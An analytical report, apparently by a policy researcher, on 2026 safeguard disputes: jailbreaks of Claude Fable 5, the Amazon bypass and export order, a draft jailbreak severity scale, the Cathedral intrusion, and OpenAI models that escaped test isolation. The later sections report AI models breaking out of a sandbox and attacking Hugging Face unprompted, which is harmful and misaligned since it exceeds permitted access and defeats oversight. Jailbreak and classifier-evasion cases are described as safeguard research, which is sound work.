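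Another participant asked how a novice would know which answers to believe. Someone trying to find a working jailbreak might collect half a dozen wrong procedures and be unable to tell them from the right one. Readers of the chemical-weapon instructions then circulating found parts that looked wrong, including an implausible timetable and an assumption that the ingredients would be easy to order.

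This is a real obstacle for an amateur with a crude jailbreak, but it would matter less with a good one. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks produced answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so a novice who obtained one would face little more than the model's ordinary mistakes. The person doing the laboratory work also need not be the one who finds the jailbreak. A funded group could hire someone to find one or buy one, which is presumably why Anthropic pays firms to look for jailbreaks on black markets.

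### Bypasses and the ASL-3 criteria

The ASL-3 red-teaming criterion concerns what realistic attackers can consistently extract. FAR.AI's six-hour result involved chemistry, so it provides little evidence of what they could extract about biology. FAR.AI's later bypass is relevant, but outsiders lack the detail to judge whether a novice could have used it to get accurate help for weeks before Anthropic noticed.

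The rapid-remediation criterion covers finding jailbreaks as well as fixing them. Anthropic patched the biology flaw after FAR.AI found it, which is evidence that Anthropic can fix a problem once someone explains it. But a group building a weapon would keep its jailbreak secret, so the more important test is whether Anthropic would have found the flaw on its own.

Anthropic had also allowed for publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available up to 20% of the time, or 73 days a year. Five public jailbreaks lasting two weeks each would total 70 days and stay within that limit, so one promptly fixed bypass cannot contradict the claim. However, the limit does not cover private jailbreaks, which are the ones that worried the critic who argued from ten hours of work.

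A failed attack is also weak evidence about whether safeguards are adequate. Testers work for a limited time with the methods they know, and FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. Anthropic could not have proved its ASL-3 finding correct by pointing to a week without a successful attack.

Repeated bypasses are more informative, which makes UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 the most troubling result here. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and had cut the success rate of the best one it found from 10% to zero on a set of hacking tasks. UK AISI still found others in every round, after OpenAI had responded to the previous ones. OpenAI's release decision therefore relied heavily on the differences between UK AISI and a real attacker. A good test of those differences would be to give an expert team ordinary accounts, leave the bans on, and measure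 how much of a long, harmful task the team could finish before OpenAI stopped it.

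## The Claude Fable 5 withdrawal and the argument over what counts as a serious bypass

FAR.AI and UK AISI reported the bypasses they found to the developers, who then worked on patches. In June 2026, Amazon reported a bypass of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to the US government, and within about a day Anthropic had cut off all customers' access to the model. Anthropic said the bypass exposed only capabilities that weaker models already had, while the government treated it as a threat to national security. They never publicly resolved the disagreement, partly because the industry had no accepted way to rate how serious a bypass is.

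### The release and Pliny's claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safeguards had to prevent ordinary users from using those abilities.

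Fable 5's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers. When a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry triggers one, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic described the safeguards as "robust enough for a general release" and said they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's main evidence, which ITPro quoted, was that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside red-teaming organizations had not found one either.

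However, according to Anthropic's own model card, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites the model card on this point. Anthropic still maintained after the release that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if UK AISI's method worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, but the launch claim depended heavily on the word "universal".

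Pliny, who had also attacked Claude Opus 4, soon claimed to have gotten past Fable 5's safeguards and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said Pliny had gotten the model to continue despite its refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. The company added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already publicly available.

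If a fallback model wrote some of the answers, the safeguards had worked as designed in those cases. The rest of the rebuttal is harder to check. Anthropic itself judged that the remaining answers offered no real help. It also said a wider review of recent use had found no successful bypass, but outsiders cannot inspect the monitoring behind that review. Anthropic was already treating a bypass as serious only if it gives someone a dangerous ability they would otherwise lack, the same test it later applied to Amazon's finding.

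### Amazon's report and the export-control order

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, to share a report on how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

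The two sides give different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early in the day and could not get it to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further explanation.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 users lost access by about 10 p.m., three days after the release.

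The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely legal basis was a 2018 law that lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs an export license. Commerce has often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but never one this broad. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

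Officials speaking to reporters largely attributed the order to Anthropic's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Several sources also told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic to expect this release to be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

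If the officials' account is right, the order was partly a penalty for a slow response, which makes it weaker evidence of how dangerous the bypass was. A developer's ability to fix jailbreaks quickly is part of the case that its safeguards are adequate, so the government was entitled to consider it. But a company can hardly show that it can fix a flaw quickly if nobody tells it what the flaw is, and it is unclear from the public record how much Anthropic knew before 1 p.m. on Friday.

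Others suspected a political motive. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic was to blame. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his remark that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it.

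### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon did not publish its report, so outsiders have had to rely on people who read it. Anthropic gave two accounts. The first, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), came on the night of the order and described a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had identified a small number of minor, previously known flaws. The company said other public models could find them without any bypass.

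Anthropic's second account, on June 30, was more detailed and slightly less reassuring. The company disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. When it tested other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

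Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed with the company. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded, she explained that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She considered the model's help ordinary defensive work, since defenders need to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. Turning the output into test scripts took several manual steps.

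Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic chose her, but she said the company was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the model, but weaker evidence about the bypass, because Moussouris said her colleagues had not read the paper.

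The government's supporters described a much bigger problem. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. "They were overly confident," the source said. An administration official said other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos.

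The official compared what the underlying models can do without safeguards, whereas Anthropic compared the models' outputs. Someone who worries mainly about the underlying model will see even a harmless leak as a sign of weak safeguards, while someone who looks at the output will ask what an attacker gained, which in this case seems to have been very little.

Anthropic's results support its narrower claim well, because a bypass of Fable 5 added almost nothing if an attacker could get the same code from Haiku 4.5. But known and deliberately planted flaws may have been too easy to reveal any difference between the models. A more useful test would apply the same technique to problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models cannot. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it did not publish a test of that kind. It also gave no success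 rates, so readers cannot tell how many attempts Haiku 4.5 needed to reproduce the exploit.

Fox Business's claim of full access has even less public support, because nobody has published an example of the model doing something that only a Mythos-class model could do. On the available evidence, Anthropic and Moussouris were probably right about the output, and the government had not shown that the bypass could produce anything worse.

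### The safety margin

Anthropic's defense also relied on a distinction between what its classifiers block and what it considers dangerous. It sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it only gets answers to requests within this margin, because those answers are unlikely to do harm. It considers a jailbreak that unblocks one specific dangerous behavior more serious, and a universal jailbreak the most serious. It classified every reported Fable 5 jailbreak as minor.

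At the start of July, Anthropic published a longer explanation of what the classifiers should block. It divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
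| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, studying malware | Allow |

Finding the flaws in Amazon's test code fits the low-risk category if other models could find them too. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, which suggests that at least one of Fable 5's outputs was outside the safety margin. Anthropic could answer that a script written to check a repair is not a weapon. However, such a script usually has to trigger the flaw to show that the repair works, so the same code could help a defender or give an attacker a start.

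A wide margin makes the safeguards stricter, but it also gives a developer more room to dismiss a bypass. Every successful attack on Fable 5 has beaten a classifier, and the company then decides whether the answer was dangerous or merely within the margin. When Amazon called the government in June, Anthropic had not yet published this breakdown, and outsiders would have struggled to argue that a bypass was or wasn't serious.

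### The new classifier and the return of the models

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government, Amazon and others. On June 26, Commerce allowed a limited group of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The technical fix was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic wrote, the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. The company conceded that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

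The 99% figure applies to one reported technique, so, like Anthropic's automated tests in May 2025, it is weak evidence about new attacks. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the reported behavior, because the model was responding to the kind of request defenders make every day. The result partly supports her prediction, since Anthropic could block the behavior, but only by also blocking more legitimate work.

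The fix is also hard to reconcile with the company's account of the bypass. If Amazon's researchers had only obtained routine defensive help that eight weaker models could provide, blocking it made the public little safer and Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic may still have had good reasons to block it, since its model was offline and the government wanted the behavior stopped. In that case, the classifier is better evidence that the company can respond to a report than that its safeguards had been inadequate.

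Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment, so the public has only Anthropic's summary, which leaves out the methods, the hours of testing and any reservations CAISI may have had. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reported that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic credited CAISI only with the general judgment that the safeguards were strong.

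Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came closest to giving an official verdict when he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. He did not say what standard the model had met. If CAISI did find the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, that finding is hard to reconcile with the decision to force the model offline, and neither Commerce nor CAISI has explained the difference.

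Commerce lifted the controls largely because of Anthropic's promises about its future conduct. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic separately offered designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards so they could test them together before broad release.

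### How the severity scale works

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every developer. It argued that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to jailbreaks of this kind. That is probably true, since UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, but it does not settle which jailbreaks should lead to a recall. In July, Anthropic proposed an answer with the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

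The scale has five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. To place a jailbreak, an assessor scores it on four axes and adds up the points:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score drops if the attacker needs expertise to separate good output from bad.
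- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once someone knows the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero.

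Capability gain matters most, because if a jailbreak scores zero on it, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without looking at the other axes. A famous, effortless jailbreak that works on every model is therefore only informational if it produces nothing that attackers couldn't already get. This follows from Anthropic's view that safeguards exist to prevent harm, and it stops developers from rushing to fix embarrassing but harmless bypasses.

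Assessors may raise the final rating above the points total if they think the points understate the danger, but they may never lower it below that total. Anthropic says they might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak produces a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, the developer cannot fix the jailbreak soon, or it becomes more dangerous when combined with other known problems.

The rule against lowering a rating protects against a developer that wants to play down a bad result, but only after someone has assigned the points. Before then, the developer can argue for zero capability gain, and it is unclear whether anyone could later raise the rating. Most disputes are therefore likely to be about the first axis.

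Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported that Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, the top of its scale, and an example of a database attack found in common tutorials as CJS-0, the bottom.

### Log4Shell and the choice of baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe logging-software flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. Even if the jailbreak could help find no other flaw and scored zero for breadth, an assessor could have raised its rating because the software was used almost everywhere.

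If someone used the same jailbreak to find the same flaw today, the rating would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. The model does the same thing in both cases, but other tools have improved.

This is sensible for a single flaw, since information that attackers already have cannot help them much. It is less convincing for a general skill such as writing exploits. Each new model that can do it adds to the tools that count as already available, so the next jailbreak looks less serious, even though attackers as a group have become more capable. Five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration were Anthropic's own. A developer can thus lower the severity of a future jailbreak simply by releasing models. (In this case GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would have been enough to make the point without any of Anthropic's models.)

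Amazon's finding shows how much the choice matters. The table applies the first axis using three possible baselines. The second and third rows are rough judgments because Amazon's report is not public.

| What attackers are assumed to have | Capability gain from the Amazon bypass | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI models available in June 2026 | None, according to Anthropic's tests | CJS-0 |
| Scanners and other conventional tools of June 2026, but no AI | None for the publicly known flaws, perhaps some for the planted ones | CJS-0, or a low band |
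| Tools available in 2023 | Probably some, since AI models that year were much weaker | Above CJS-0, depending on the other axes |

Anthropic's proposal clearly supports the first row, because it counts weaker AI models among existing tools. But for biological and chemical weapons, both Anthropic and OpenAI have used fixed baselines like the one in the third row. A baseline fixed at one date keeps the standard from loosening as models improve, but it eventually makes developers block things that anyone can get elsewhere. A moving baseline avoids this but can hide a gradual rise in overall danger.

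The other axes would probably have kept the rating modest even with an older baseline. Moussouris described several manual steps, which lowers the score for ease of weaponization. Discoverability was also low because Amazon initially kept the technique private, but it rose within days when press reports outlined the method.

The government was concerned about what the bypass might have done on harder tasks, which none of the three rows covers. If the bypass had unlocked the model's full abilities, as Fox Business reported it did, the capability gain would have been high on any of these baselines, and the rating could have reached CJS-3 or CJS-4. An assessor would need to know how the technique performs on the hardest problems the model can solve. Amazon's examples were too easy to show this, so on June 12 it was too early to rate the bypass CJS-0 with confidence or to assume the worst, as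 the government apparently did.

The baseline was also about to rise. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Chinese open models were starting to show cyber abilities similar to those of models from the major American labs. Moussouris expected many foreign and open models to match Fable and Mythos within months. Once anyone can download a model that good, even a complete bypass of Fable 5 would score close to zero on the scale. That would not reassure defenders, but it would weaken the case for restricting one American company's model.

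### Who should decide how serious a jailbreak is

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, called Anthropic's four criteria a reasonable start but objected to who was writing them. It argued that companies that own the scale for judging their own models will have a credibility problem, much as software vendors would if they rated their own vulnerabilities. Its writer wanted an independent body to take over the work, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the writer disclosed being a founding member of that project. The project's founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the companies would keep some influence, but alongside government agencies and other outsiders.

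The Amazon case gives this criticism some weight. Anthropic, whose model was offline, tested the rival models, chose the outside expert, reported CAISI's view and helped write a scale on which its own results imply the lowest rating. These judgments may all be correct, but nobody without a stake in the outcome had published a way to confirm them. Amazon's role in drafting the scale offers some protection against bias because Amazon had first raised the alarm, but its investment in Anthropic weakens that protection.

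The newsletter also objected that a severity score leaves out where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. Software security has had this problem for about two decades with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score on which Anthropic patterned its scale. Organizations used CVSS to decide what to fix first, although it does not measure whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The US government has since moved its agencies to a method that includes such factors. Governments could easily misuse Anthropic's scale in the same way if they start treating a CJS score as grounds for a recall.

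Four days before Anthropic announced its plan, CNAS proposed putting CAISI and the National Security Agency in charge of receiving reports of jailbreaks, reproducing them, testing them on models from across the industry and rating them. CNAS's scale has four axes: how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, how dangerous the content is, how widely people could obtain the method, and whether it works in a single exchange or through long agent tasks. These overlap with Anthropic's axes, but Anthropic has no separate axis for the last one, which matters because a serious cyberattack takes many steps.

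CNAS agrees with Anthropic that abilities that are already available should score low, but it would have a government lab run the comparison, which is a better arrangement. If a government lab had tried Amazon's technique on eight other models on June 12, it could have told officials within days, perhaps sooner, whether the weakness was common or a special danger. The lab would need to publish at least a summary, since outsiders learned almost nothing from CAISI's test of Fable 5's safeguards in June.

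Anthropic asked for comments on its draft scale and invited other developers to join. In late November 2026 its page still described the scale as an early draft, and no revised version appears to have followed. OpenAI uses its own criteria for severe jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber had warned that a separate scale at each company would be the worst outcome.

### Complaints that the safeguards blocked too much

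Many users had the opposite complaint from Amazon's. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that soon after the launch, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the question worked normally a day or so later. Anthropic had also planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing rival frontier models. After a day of angry reactions, it agreed to tell those users when it switched them to Opus 4.8.

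The complaints grew after the June fix. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris pointed out that the new classifier sometimes blocks requests for coding and debugging, which defenders do every day. She wrote that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos 5, so those that most need help would have to use a weaker model, while attackers could use foreign models without such limits. She also feared that other American developers would adopt oversensitive filters to avoid facing export controls themselves.

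Zvi Mowshowitz was more forgiving. He found it annoying that Fable 5 would not discuss its own system card, but wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he understood why Anthropic wanted to avoid missing harmful requests, and that he had not otherwise run into the classifiers. Experiences probably differed because people use the model for different things. Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions includes people who use Fable 5 to write emails or plan holidays, so it could be accurate even if security engineers or biologists met the filters constantly.

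In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirmed that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's tests had suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that they could not find elsewhere, and training a more precise classifier before launch would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define harmful content and retraining the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, so professional researchers cannot use the model for much of their work.

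Overblocking matters to the adequacy of safeguards because it creates pressure to loosen them. None of the seven ASL-3 deployment criteria limits how many harmless requests a company may block, and a classifier that refused every biology question would do well on a jailbreak test. That result would be weak evidence of how well the narrower classifier that replaces it resists jailbreaks. In August, Anthropic said it had checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It published the 85% drop in fallbacks but no figures for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses or how much work it takes to jailbreak.

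Anthropic has also tried to reduce the conflict by checking who its users are. Security teams can apply to its verification program for advanced cyber abilities on several newer models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and the company runs a similar program for life scientists. Verification would let Anthropic keep strict filters for unverified users without applying them to every defender. But the company's claims about misuse then depend on how well it vets applicants and how closely it monitors approved accounts, and a jailbreak test of the public model can't measure either.

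## Security incidents used as evidence against a determination

Testers can attack a public model to check its misuse safeguards, but they can't easily check whether someone could steal its weights, so critics have instead cited break-ins that became public. In its ASL-3 security declaration, Anthropic claimed to be "highly protected" against weight theft by the attackers it listed. A breach of its sales records would not by itself disprove that claim.

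A break-in to a company's other systems counts against its claim that its model weights are well protected only if such break-ins are more likely at companies with poorly protected weights. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a determined tester could get into the office software of 80% of companies with poorly protected weights and 60% of companies with well-protected weights. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a company's weights were poorly protected should raise that to 57% after such a break-in. The increase should be much larger if the tester reached a machine that stores weights.

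### What Cathedral reached at Anthropic

In October 2026, the cybersecurity startup Cathedral told Anthropic that its own AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems. The agents went through third-party software and took less than 12 hours, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). Cathedral described its findings in a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed. Anthropic replied in statements to the newspaper, and its page of security announcements, *Security*, lists no post about the intrusion.

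Cathedral and Anthropic agree that Cathedral gained access to Anthropic's systems. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral reported reaching meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which it said held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said Cathedral never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

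Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12-hour figure therefore covers only the successful phase. The failed attempts are mild evidence in Anthropic's favor, though Cathedral does not appear to have confirmed them.

According to Anthropic, Cathedral breached office software, while the ASL-3 determination covered the weights. By then, Anthropic had also replaced the policy version that contained the phrase "highly protected". The intrusion therefore does not show that Anthropic broke a promise about weight theft.

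The Cathedral incident is still some evidence about weight security. Thieves could use internal messages to learn who works on which systems and whom to impersonate, and Anthropic's own threat model includes attacks through employees. Cathedral was a small private company, much closer to the criminal groups and corporate spies that the 2025 standard covered than to the state programs it left out. Cathedral did not reach the weights, but it said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, so this is only weak evidence that it could not have reached them.

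Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). He said every company struggles with the risks of connecting outside applications to its systems, but Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had already criticized the company for relying on conventional commercial software.

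Stamos's judgment fits the evidence better than the reaction of a senior Trump administration official, who was shocked that Cathedral could so quickly get into sensitive systems at a company whose technology the official compared to nuclear weapons material. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the official as worrying that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. The worry is reasonable for staff messages, which could contain valuable research ideas. But the ASL-3 security standard protects only weights, so a company could meet it and still lose the knowledge needed to build a similar model.

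### The dispute over Cathedral's conduct

Cathedral ran its test under an Anthropic program that authorizes outside researchers to look for flaws and report them. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the program's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral said it had followed best practice for security research. 凤凰网 also reported that Cathedral had notified the vendors of the affected software and withheld their names for security reasons.

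Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements, which omit the rule Cathedral allegedly broke and the number of records it opened. A researcher can usually prove access to a salary database without reading many salaries. It is also unclear whose permission Cathedral needed, since Anthropic can authorize tests of its own systems but not necessarily of a vendor's software that other customers also use.

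Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, so a dramatic finding about a famous company helps its business. It had raised $160 million and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic had an interest in making the intrusion sound small. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Cathedral's draft called the weakness of ordinary business software a wake-up call for every American company, which is a more modest claim than saying Claude's weights were at risk.

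If Cathedral broke the rules, that would reflect badly on Cathedral, but the flaws would be just as real, and a criminal would not have followed the rules either. The accusation of incomplete disclosure matters more. If Anthropic can't rely on Cathedral's account of what it did, Anthropic's assurance that nobody touched the weights depends on its own records. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged "some" of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. This is better than noticing nothing, but it doesn't show how much the monitoring missed.

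### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human telling them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it used only internally. It had isolated them from the internet and turned off some safeguards to see what they could do. In a technical report, OpenAI wrote that the models got around the isolation and also broke into its own research infrastructure. It concluded that they were trying to solve the test, and that the research model was responsible for much of the activity.

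Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed its models' role on July 21. Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible, and that the immediate consequences were limited. Perrigo reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that OpenAI's employees were unaware of the attack for several days.

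OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 was safe enough to release concerned preventing customer misuse with all the safeguards on, so the incident does not contradict it. OpenAI argued that its product guardrails would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. This is plausible, but it is the company's own judgment after the fact, and an attack that is detected may not be stopped. The argument also does not cover internal tests, when the safeguards may be off and the models may be more capable than anything on sale.

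The incident is stronger evidence about OpenAI's internal security, which its framework also requires to meet a High standard. If a model could get from an isolated test environment into the research infrastructure, a human attacker with the same initial access and a similar model might be able to do the same. Whether that attacker could then copy any model weights depends on where OpenAI stores them and what else protects them.

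OpenAI also had warnings. Its agents began communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Barry (2026) wrote that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. This makes the incident less surprising as a display of ability and the weak containment harder to excuse. It also supports the concern behind the Midas Project's February complaint.

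### Whether the research model had reached the Critical threshold

Two critics questioned how OpenAI had classified the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Fortune (2026) that the research model seemed to him to have met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would put Critical-level safeguards in place before going further. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed that the models reached that level on a plain reading of the framework.

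The classification matters because a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI describes two ways for a model to reach the threshold:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel cyberattacks from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

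The incident falls well short of proving the first. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw, but one successful campaign is little evidence about "many" critical systems. The second fits much better. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they planned and carried out the attack over several days in pursuit of a broader goal. OpenAI could still question whether the strategy was novel or the targets were well defended, especially since the models used credentials that other organizations had left exposed. The fact that the safeguards were turned off doesn't weaken the case, because the threshold measures what a model can do without them.

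In its first account of the attack, OpenAI promised to take the results of its investigation to its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee. In August it partly answered its critics, writing that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, which it said had played no part in the attack.

OpenAI's answer is clear about Sol but doesn't name the research model, which had done most of the work. If "previous models" includes the research model, OpenAI should explain how it ruled out Critical capability after the attack. The public evidence doesn't prove Calvin and Johnston right, but they didn't need proof under the "cannot rule out" standard that OpenAI was applying to Astra.

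On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, citing both Astra and the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had paused work on Astra and now required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing. These are substantial measures, but a new definition of Critical could make it impossible to settle whether the research model met the old one.

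### Anthropic's own test incidents and the regulators

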